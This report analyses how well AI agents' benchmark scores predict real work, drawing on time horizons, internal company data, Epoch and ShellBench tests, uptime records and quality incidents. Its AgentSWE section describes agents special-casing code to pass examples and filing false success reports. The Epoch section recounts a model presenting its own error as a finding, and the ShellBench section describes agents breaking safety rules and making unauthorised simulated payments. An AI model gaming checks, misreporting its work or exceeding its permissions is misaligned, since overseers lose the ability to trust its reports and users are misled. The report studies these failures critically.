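By spring 2026 the 228 tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models' time horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours, and METR warned in May that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

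There are so few long tasks that a handful can decide the result. When METR removed the 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few optimisation tasks on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. For an earlier stage of the chart, *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in an important range of lengths. Many were cybersecurity contests, so a developer could have raised its model's horizon by training on similar contests.

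*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

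Some of the new tasks can't be scored as a simple pass or fail. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A company that needs this kind of judgment can't infer much from a week-long time horizon on software tasks.

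Human times are also harder to establish for longer tasks, because METR more often has to rely on an expert's guess. METR estimates that about 80% of these guesses are within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three. The lengths of the tasks that look longest are probably overestimated, which would make 50% horizons too high for the best models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found an error in the other direction, because METR averages only the successful human attempts. Accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

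The same re-analysis found that different ways of treating the human times change the doubling time by less than 10%, but a consistent error in those times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The past rate of improvement is therefore much better established than the horizon of any one model, which is what a buyer mostly needs. The past rate helps forecasters only to a degree, because *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows four growth curves that fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts.

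### What OpenAI and Google found in their own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) presents data on how the company's researchers use coding agents, including both a peak figure and something closer to a dependable one. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reports that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

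To calculate the success rates, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether the agent in each researcher's session had succeeded. OpenAI sorted tasks by an estimate of how long they would have taken a person. It left out sessions with uncertain outcomes and any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI did not have contractors time the tasks or use a fixed test suite to measure success.

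A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), brought the figures up to October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the rates at which agents succeeded without anyone stepping in:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models may not explain all of this improvement, because the mix of tasks also changed and researchers may have learned what to delegate. The type of work matters at least as much as its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. A single time horizon for "research work" averages over both kinds of task.

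Google's figure comes from its October 2026 model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam, whose comparison follows, describes the figure as data on how people use AI inside the company, and writes that Google is only starting to match the detail of OpenAI's disclosures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated, but that people remain involved and AI has not significantly accelerated the whole process.

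### Naam's comparison

The writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these internal figures with test-based horizons at 80% success and found that the test-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly mislead people about what AI can do in real work.

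Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the companies' figures with an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model anywhere on 1 September. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare each company's figure with an estimate for its own model. Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and 177 gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If the smaller ratios use the same internal figures, the test horizons for the companies' own models are a little over 6 hours.

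OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check of Naam's 12-minute figure for the company. If tasks in the two bands average 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a logistic curve through the October rates crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The 16-minute result is an extrapolation to much shorter tasks, but it is close enough to 12 minutes to make Naam's figure believable.

The test-based side of the comparison is weaker because METR did not measure those horizons. Naam estimated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score with no natural unit. Converting that score into hours depends on how the index relates to METR's horizons, and METR's own estimates become unreliable in the range where recent models fall. Still, the matched estimate is not obviously too high. If the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures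 usually are, a curve as steep as GPT-5's would put Astra's 80% horizon at about 7 hours. METR's alternative curves would make that horizon longer, which would increase Naam's ratio.

A more serious problem is that METR and OpenAI may be basing their human times on people with different levels of experience. METR's contractors start without any knowledge of the project, as a new hire would, and METR acknowledges that its times are probably too long for someone who already has that knowledge. If a contractor needs three hours for a task that an OpenAI researcher would finish in one, and OpenAI's classifier estimates the researcher's time, the ratio falls from 33 to 11.

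The tasks and the standard of success differ as well. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while a researcher's request may depend on an earlier conversation or a half-formed idea. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they also score lower when people grade the whole result than when automatic tests check it. OpenAI's figure also excludes any task in which a person intervened, even if the agent would have finished it without help.

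Some failures also come from requests that no agent could have completed, an objection critics have raised with Naam. These failures reduce an 80% horizon proportionally more than a 50% horizon. If 10% of the requests to GPT-5 at every length were impossible or badly specified, and its curve held for the rest, its 50% horizon would fall from 137 minutes to 104 and its 80% horizon from 25 minutes to 11. If 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon, because it would have to complete all the others just to reach 80%. METR checks its tasks and repairs broken ones, so this problem lowers its horizons much less.

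These faults make the ratio of 33 fragile, but a large shortfall remains unexplained. A model with a 50% horizon of a working week and a curve like GPT-5's should succeed at about 90% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 83% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% and 35% without help. These comparisons don't depend on the Epoch index, though OpenAI's researchers may have used several models during the month.

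Expressed this way, agents succeed about half as often in internal work as in the tests. That sounds like a much smaller gap than a horizon 33 times shorter, but both descriptions fit the same curves. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a moderate drop in success at every length greatly shortens the length at which success crosses 80%. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch amplifies this effect. If internal tasks follow the same pattern, agents with internal horizons of 2 minutes and 30 minutes have almost equal ability, but the ratio of test horizon to internal horizon would be about 200 for the first and 13 for the second. For a manager with a queue of three-hour tasks, the success rate at three hours is the more useful number.

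Naam could not include Anthropic, which has not published comparable data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic puts the share of its AI research that Claude "led" at 26% in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Anthropic uses "led" to mean that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised, so the percentage can't be converted into a time horizon.

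### One effective figure for each required success rate

METR reads an agent's 50% and 80% horizons from one curve, fitted to the same runs under the same conditions, so the two do not correspond to design capacity and effective capacity. The 80% horizon is much shorter only because it requires the agent to succeed more often. Moving the agent from a test to a company's own work also makes the horizon much shorter, but it does so by changing the operating conditions, as when a factory goes from a trial run to an ordinary week.

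| Required success rate | In tests | In OpenAI's internal work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About a working week (Faisal, for GPT-6 Astra) | About 2.2 hours (from the October success rates) |
| 80% | A little over 6 hours (from Naam's ratios) | About 12 minutes (from Naam's ratios) |

All four entries are rough, and the two in the first column come from different methods, but the longest is still about 200 times the shortest. A vendor could quote any of them as the length of task its agent can handle. Wu and Negi's effective capacity for wireless channels also varies, depending on how much lateness the user accepts.

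The success rate a company should require depends on the consequences of failure. Suppose checking a result takes 30% as long as doing the task, checkers catch every failure, and staff redo failed tasks from scratch. For every 100 hours of work the company delegates, an 80% success rate saves 50 hours, a 50% rate saves 20, and the 35% rate OpenAI saw on its longest tasks saves 5. Below 30%, using the agent takes more time than it saves. This company could reasonably delegate tasks well beyond the 80% time horizon. A company that lets an agent issue refunds unchecked may need a 99.9% success rate, and METR's data don't provide a time horizon for that rate.

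## Grading AI work by the standard expected of professionals

The support agent's 80% acceptance rate was invented. Real acceptance rates take more work to obtain than scores on automatic tests, because someone has to decide what a professional would accept and then judge each piece of work against that standard. Several teams did this in 2026 and found that even the best models produced a lot of work that fell short. The measured loss depends on whether partly correct work gets any credit.

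OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The same model completed 62.5% of the everyday office tasks in the ShellBench benchmark, and its work met 65% of the requirements in a test at the research organisation Epoch AI. Mathematics and office work are different jobs, so the difference between these scores isn't the gap between design and effective capacity, which measures a loss on the same work. But the scores do show that a buyer can infer little about office work from a model's best results.

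### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has repeatedly tried to give its own staff's work to AI models. Its *how close is ai to taking my job* proposes picking tasks that people do regularly at work, seeing how well AI does them, and checking again as models improve. In that first attempt, by one researcher, AI failed every task.

In the larger October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

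In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's researchers graded AI systems' work by hand against a rubric, a list of requirements that reflects what they expect of their colleagues. The top scorers, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

Hong and colleagues call a score of 65% a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The score also does not mean that the model did 65% of the job, since the requirements it met may have been the easy ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about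 the models. A report with this kind of error could meet most of a rubric's requirements and still mislead anyone who relied on it.

The researchers also removed one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch has automated part of this everyday work. A model that usually succeeds is good enough for it, presumably because a colleague can quickly spot a bad chart and ask for another. Removing the task makes sense for tracking what AI still can't do, but it changes what the main result means. If researchers remove each task that models learn to do, the models will always fail at the tasks that remain.

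The November round covered six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch would expect of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any company that hopes to use the same models to check work.

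The two leading models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Naam used to estimate time horizons. A buyer relying on the index would have expected about the same quality from both. The 17-point difference also weakens Naam's conversion of index scores into hours of real work.

Epoch's October test is not enough to show that Claude Fable 5.2 is the better worker overall. It had only 11 tasks, so a complete failure on one can lower a model's average by up to nine points. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which covers another benchmark of professional work, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2. That benchmark had 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, although they judged Astra bad at software engineering. Epoch's ranking is therefore of little use to a company that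 does none of the kinds of work Epoch tested.

### Partial credit and the number of usable outputs

Suppose an agent writes ten reports, and each one meets 80% of the requirements. The average score is 80%, but every report needs revision before anyone can use it. A second agent writes ten reports, and eight meet every requirement while two meet none. Its average is also 80%, but eight of its reports are ready to use.

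| | Ten reports at 80% each | Eight perfect reports and two useless ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average rubric score | 80% | 80% |
| Reports usable without revision | 0 | 8 |

This resembles the difference between System A and System B, except that here the errors are spread across the parts of each output instead of across repeated attempts.

Errors on separate requirements compound just as errors on separate steps do. An agent that independently meets each of eight requirements 94% of the time will meet all eight on 61% of tasks (0.94⁸). With partial credit, the same agent would score 94%, which is also correct, but a manager who needs finished work should plan on 61%.

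Effective capacity counts work below the required standard as a loss, so it must be measured by the number of finished outputs, not the average score. Every model in Epoch's November test therefore had an effective capacity of zero on those tasks. The best average score had risen from 65% to 82% in about a month, but the number of tasks that AI could take over had not changed.

### Everyday tasks and professional assignments

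*ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026), released in November 2026, gives no partial credit. It tested 12 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as reconciling expenses or finding the current version of a document, for a total of 53,100 runs. The choice of tasks drew on more than 10 million anonymized requests from real users.

*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) gives a median of 43 words per request and 188 files per workspace for the 90 tasks that have rubrics. The files include emails, receipts, chat logs and spreadsheets, and most tasks add a complication such as an outdated record, two similar accounts or a malicious instruction. The rubrics contain 721 criteria, about eight per task, and an agent has to meet every required one. For the other ten tasks, a program grades the agent's work by running code.

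GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, passed 61.4%. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that an attempt cost about 17 cents with Sol and $1.01 with Astra. Dividing cost by success rate gives about 28 cents per completed task for Sol and $1.62 for Astra, so Astra is a poor choice for anyone paying by the task, even though it had the highest score.

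The acceptance standard made a large difference to the pass rate on one task, in which agents had to recommend a restaurant for a group dinner. They chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts met every requirement. Another 331 failed solely because the recommendation didn't name the files that supported the group's budget or timing. The pass rate was therefore 29%, but it would have been 91% without that requirement. An accountant checking expense claims would probably insist on the supporting files, but friends going to dinner would not care. Neither percentage is the agents' true acceptance rate, because users set their own standards.

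EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports that 2,589 of the 26,151 runs that met the correctness requirements, or about 10%, broke a safety rule. In some of these runs, the agent recommended simulated payments that it should not have. A company that graded only for correctness would have accepted all 2,589.

Koc also reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three tries and 48.8% all three times. If every task had been equally hard, a 62.5% success rate would have made those figures about 95% and 24%, so Astra's failures are partly concentrated in a fixed set of tasks, as System B's are. Each run was graded only once, and an inconsistent grader would make the agent look less consistent than it is.

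The choice of scaffold made little difference to the scores, which averaged between 42.9% with Claude Code and 45.2% with OpenClaw. Scaffolds had a large effect on CORE-Bench Hard, perhaps because reproducing research requires tools that are more specialised than those for everyday tasks. The OpenClaw Foundation helped develop the benchmark, which is a reason for some caution about OpenClaw's narrow lead.

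Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, uses longer assignments. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), more than 250 professionals in 55 industries supplied 1,490 tasks that would take a person hours to weeks, such as preparing a legal filing, building a financial model or designing a manufactured part. An agent passes only if it delivers a correct and complete product.

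In July, the best system, OpenAI's Codex scaffold with GPT-5.5, completed 26.2% of the assignments. It completed 8.6% of the hardest ones, compared with 2.6% for the average system. Extra computing didn't solve the problem. One version of the test cost $630 and used 763 million tokens, and the success rate was still 2.9%.

Newer models do much better. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, a more recent leaderboard, lists scores of 74.4% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 73.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 71.6% for Claude Opus 5.5, but even the top model leaves more than half of the leaderboard's 122 tasks unsolved. Comparing 74.4% with July's 26.2% would greatly overstate the progress, because the July figure counts only finished assignments.

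| Test | Score for work that is partly right | Work that met every requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's November test, Claude Fable 5.2 | 82% | No tasks |
| Snorkel AI's leaderboard, top result | 74.4% | Fewer than half of 122 tasks |
| ShellBench's dinner task, all attempts | 98% chose the right restaurant | 29% |

### Work that passes the examples it was built on

A buyer often judges a system by a demonstration. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how well success on a few examples predicts success on the rest of the job. They asked coding agents to build or improve other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific papers or answers questions about a database. For most tasks, the coding agent received a written list of requirements and two example cases. The researchers then ran the resulting agent on six new cases that covered more of the requirements.

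They define the "fidelity" of the product as:

fidelity = validity × average share of the requirement satisfied

Validity is 1 if the product starts, gives readable output and obeys the rules, and 0 otherwise. The difference between fidelity on the examples and fidelity on new cases is close to the gap between design and effective capacity, because it compares what a system does in a demonstration with what it does afterwards.

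In 11 of the 50 attempts to create an agent from scratch, the resulting agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples. Those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the new cases. Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026) describes one of them, a 2,073-line database program that recognised phrases from the two examples and contained ready-made queries for them. It scored 96 at the end of development and failed all six new cases.

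Selecting the attempts with the highest example scores exaggerates the drop on new cases, because some of those scores were partly luck or special-casing. Wang and colleagues got a fairer measure when they rebuilt all ten products with a longer time limit. The average fell from 70.3 on the examples to 31.5 on new cases, though part of that drop comes from requirements the examples didn't cover. The tasks that asked for improvements to a working agent avoid this problem, because the researchers drew the practice and new cases from the same pool. On those tasks, the average gain was 13.1 points on the practice cases and 1.8 on the new ones.

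Reading the code did not help to find the bad products. Excluding the weakest model, an AI judge gave an average code score of 44.2 to products that failed completely and 45.8 to products that worked at least partly. The coding agents' own final reports were a little more useful, and their admissions of failure were more reliable than their claims of success. Nine of 61 reports claimed success that the records contradicted, but no report that admitted partial failure turned out to be wrong.

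The same coding agent could also produce very different products from the same instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol added a feature to a tutoring program three times, and the results scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. A vendor that demonstrated only the third would be showing a real result but giving a misleading impression of what the agent does dependably. All the models in the main comparison are older than GPT-6, so newer ones may score well above the study's best averages of 19.1 for new agents and 31.6 for additions to existing ones.

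Automatic tests can miss problems in ordinary software as well. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified has agents fix real bugs in open-source programs and uses the projects' own tests to check the fixes. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 fixes by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Their reasons included poor code quality and damage to other parts of the program. The agents could not respond to comments, as a human programmer would, so some of the rejected fixes may have needed only small changes.

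### Rework and scrap

Factories scrap some defective units and rework others, so they often record two yields. First-pass yield is the share of units that are right without repair, and final yield also includes the repaired ones. If ten reports each meet 80% of their requirements and staff can fix them all, the first-pass yield is zero and the final yield is 100%.

The value of such a batch depends on the repair time. Suppose a person needs 60 minutes to write a report from scratch and five minutes to check one. Staff would need 600 minutes to write ten reports without an agent. If each of the 80% reports takes 20 minutes to repair, checking and repairing all ten takes 250 minutes and saves 350. The other agent's batch, with eight perfect reports and two to rewrite, takes 170 minutes and saves 430. The two batches therefore have fairly similar value despite very different first-pass yields.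 But if each repair takes 50 minutes, the first batch saves only 50 minutes.

A rubric score doesn't show how long a repair will take. An agent that left out the names of its supporting files could probably add them in a minute. Rubio-Licht reports that 51% of the failures in ShellBench involved missing information, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected it. A short follow-up request might therefore be enough to fix about 44% of all failures. GPT-6 Astra's faulty pilot experiment would need much more work, because someone would have to notice the low token budget, run the experiment again and rewrite the conclusions.

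Someone also has to read a mostly correct report closely to find the missing 20%, which may take more work than fixing it. Rework also takes up the time of skilled people, who are often the scarcest part of the system. OEE counts only units that are right the first time, so it treats a one-minute repair and a complete rewrite as the same loss. It gives a safe estimate of what a company can use without human help, but it understates what the company's staff and the AI can produce together.

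### Human work and human graders

People's work often fails review too. Epoch says it would have rejected or revised the models' work had it come from an employee, but most professional jobs normally involve revision, and editors return nearly every first draft. The employee standard tests whether work is ready to use. A fairer comparison with people would use the same rubric to grade first drafts that employees wrote under the same conditions as the models, in a single attempt and without advice.

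For comparison, the maintainers in METR's study also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Either standards had changed or reviewers disagree a good deal about what is acceptable. To avoid penalizing agents for this inconsistency, METR divides each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent whose fixes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

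Such inconsistency distorts results more when work must pass every criterion. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that work meets. With eight criteria, perfect work would fail 15% of the time (1 − 0.98⁸), but under partial credit it would still score 98% on average. Graders also wrongly pass criteria, but a strict standard gives them many more chances to fail good work than to pass bad work. This is the best argument for also reporting a partial score, particularly when another AI model does the grading, as in AgentSWE.

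Even so, a partial score doesn't measure capacity, because a company can't send a customer a contract that is only 80% complete. The company can reduce grading errors by having a second person review the failures.

### Crossing the standard one task at a time

All-or-nothing grading can also make progress look slower than it is and then suddenly faster, so an agent can seem useless for a long job until shortly before it becomes good at it. If the agent that meets each of eight requirements 94% of the time improves to 99%, its score rises by five points under partial credit, but its completion rate rises from 61% to 92%. On a task with 50 requirements, the same improvement would raise the completion rate from under 5% to about 61%.

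The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, may be at an early stage of this process. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 achieved the higher rate, about twice the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8, tested in the same round.

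Models reached the standard on Epoch's chart task in much the same way, and Hong and colleagues expect them to reach it on other tasks as they improve. A company that tests AI on its own work should therefore keep counting the tasks that models have already mastered. That way it can see the number of tasks it can hand over grow, even while the average score on the rest stays well below 100%.

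## What records of deployed systems show: outages, delays, human review and incidents

Even an agent that meets every requirement of a task produces nothing while its servers are down. AI companies publish status pages showing the share of time each service was working, usually over the last 90 days. The table's figures come from two OpenAI pages, one for the winter (OpenAI, 2026) and one from late November, and two Anthropic pages, one from June (Anthropic, 2026) and one from August (Anthropic, 2026). An API is the connection through which a company's software sends requests to a model.

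| Status page | Chat service | API | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Anthropic, 10 June 2026 | 98.82% | 99.17% | 99.02% |
| Anthropic, 26 August 2026 | 99.36% | 99.46% | 99.38% |
| OpenAI, late November 2026 | 99.26% | 99.97% | 99.94% |

Over 90 days, each 0.1% of downtime is a little over two hours. Anthropic's API was down for about 18 hours in the 90 days to June and 12 hours in the 90 days to August. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) put the downtime at roughly 20 hours in the 90 days to late April, which it described as substandard for enterprise use.

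Downtime on this scale would be a minor loss for the invented support agent. The example assumed 98% availability, which gave 706 acceptable answers a day. At Anthropic's August figure of 99.46%, the agent would produce 716. It would lose an average of only four acceptable answers a day to downtime, compared with 179 to poor quality.

Downtime comes in blocks, though. Anthropic listed incidents on ten of the 15 days from 12 to 26 August, including nearly three hours of raised error rates on the morning of the 24th. A company that needs the agent most at 9 a.m. on Mondays can't use average uptime to decide how many staff to have ready.

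Frequent short interruptions also harm long tasks more than short ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counted roughly 166 incidents on OpenAI's status page in about nine months, or one every 40 hours. If each incident interrupted all work, a one-minute request would have a 0.04% chance of being interrupted and an eight-hour agent task about an 18% chance. Most incidents affect only some services, so the real risk is lower, but the ratio between the two tasks holds. An agent that can't resume where it stopped has to start over. A buyer with long tasks therefore needs to know the time between interruptions as well as the total downtime.

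### What counts as downtime

OpenAI's November availability figure for ChatGPT, 99.26%, is lower than that of any of its 16 component services. Ordinary conversations were available 99.95% of the time, and Agent, the least dependable service, 99.55%. The downtimes of all 16 add up to about 0.80%, close to the 0.74% for ChatGPT as a whole, so OpenAI appears to count ChatGPT as down whenever at least one service is down. Over 90 days, a person who only chatted would have lost about an hour of service, and one who relied on Agent nearly ten. OpenAI warns that an individual customer's availability may differ because its figures average over all models, subscription levels and types of error.

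Independent trackers can report much lower uptime. In October 2026, APIStatus.watch's *Is Claude down?* put Claude's uptime over 90 days at 85.33%, equivalent to 13 days of downtime. It counted 44 days with degraded performance or outages, although a typical incident lasted 71 minutes. One fault on Anthropic's website for developers stayed open for more than six days.

The length of an incident is a poor guide to how much work it stopped. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 24 November 2026* (2026) lists an incident of 164 hours and 37 minutes that began when the Claude add-in disappeared from Excel, Word and PowerPoint for people with personal Microsoft accounts. Work accounts and Claude's main functions were unaffected. If the tracker counted it as a full outage, it would lower a 90-day uptime figure by 7.6 percentage points. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) lists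 78 minutes of errors across all the main Claude models, which probably stopped far more work.

Incident counts depend on what companies choose to declare. APIStatus.watch's *API Reliability Report Q3 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic third among 71 online services, with 32 incidents that the company itself rated as major or critical. A company that reports every small fault will look worse in such a ranking than one that doesn't.

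Reports from users avoid this problem, but they can also rise because a service has more users. Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector, counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of daily problem reports. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that four AI services in the US had a total of six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Ookla used a single median for the whole period of nearly 16 months, so a service whose audience grew quickly would pass the threshold more easily towards the end. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in early 2026, so some of Claude's 39 days may reflect new users.

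A company can guard against outages by keeping a second provider. If two services are each down 0.5% of the time and fail independently, both will be down at once for about three minutes in 90 days. But ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all had outages at the same time on 3 September 2026. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the providers identified no common cause. The overlap may have been a coincidence, but the three-minute estimate is only as good as the assumption that outages are independent. Estimates for models that make the same mistakes have the same weakness.

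### Slow answers and usage limits

Availability figures leave out delay. A model may take minutes to answer a difficult question while the service still counts as available. APIStatus.watch lists an average response time of 170 milliseconds for Claude, but this is how quickly Claude's status endpoint replies. The model's delay depends on which model is used, the length of the task and the amount of reasoning, so a company has to measure it on its own requests.

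Providers can also shorten the delay by lowering quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, explains that some users of its coding agent waited so long for answers that the program seemed to have frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks. Users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April. In OEE terms, the March change raised performance and lowered quality, and only a measure that included both could show whether users were better off overall.

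Usage limits also stop subscribers who have used up their allowance, even when the service is working perfectly. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a fault that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning from some conversations. The agent became forgetful, and the software had to process old text again, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits sooner than expected. The fault reduced both the quality and the amount of work these users could get from the agent, without causing any downtime.

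Billing problems can also reduce availability to zero for some customers while the models are running. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 2 December 2026* (2026) describes a 74-minute incident in which Anthropic was slow to apply credits that customers had bought, leaving some of them blocked.

### When answers get worse without an outage

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a clearer case of hidden loss, in which three infrastructure faults intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025 while the service stayed up.

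One fault sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another made servers occasionally produce out-of-place text, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The third could exclude the most probable next token, or piece of text, from the software's choices. Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip, and the faults affected them differently, so users' complaints followed no clear pattern.

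The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers then made it worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16%, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Some customers were affected more than others, because once a conversation had reached the wrong server, later messages tended to go there too. On Google Cloud's Vertex AI service, the fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests.

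If a similar fault hit 16% of the support agent's requests for a full day and halved their acceptance rate, the agent would produce 649 acceptable answers instead of 706. An outage of about two hours would reduce the total by about as much, but staff would know which requests still needed an answer. After the quality fault, they would have 233 bad answers that looked finished, up from 176.

Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its tests did not show the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The status-page record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that Anthropic had fixes in place by 12 September and closed the incident on the 17th. Anthropic says that the faults were purely technical and that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The cause matters less for estimating effective capacity than the fact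 that acceptance rates can change without notice.

The faults of spring 2026 followed the same pattern. In addition to reducing effort and deleting reasoning, Anthropic added an instruction on 16 April that limited the length of the agent's messages. The change had passed several weeks of internal tests, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after adding it. None of the three changes affected the API, so two companies could have used the same model in the same week, one through the coding agent and one through the API, and got different quality.

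Differences between providers can be just as large for open-weight models, which any company can download and run. In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at several hosting companies on math competition problems. The model scored 93.3% at the best hosts and 80% on Microsoft's Azure, where older software ignored the setting for how much the model should reason. Hosts have changed their software since then, but a buyer still can't assume that every company selling access to a model will match its published score.

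A regular test on a fixed set of a company's own requests would catch some of these changes. The test would need more than 100 requests a day, because a sample of 100 could easily miss a fall like the one in the example, from 80% to 73.6%.

### Time spent prompting, waiting and checking

Service records also leave out the time people spend working with AI. METR (2026) has run two randomized trials that measure this time for software developers, who write instructions, wait for results, check them and redo what is wrong.

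In the trial from early 2025, METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR chose at random whether to allow AI tools. Most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. Tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. At that rate, a developer completes 16% fewer tasks in the same time (1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84).

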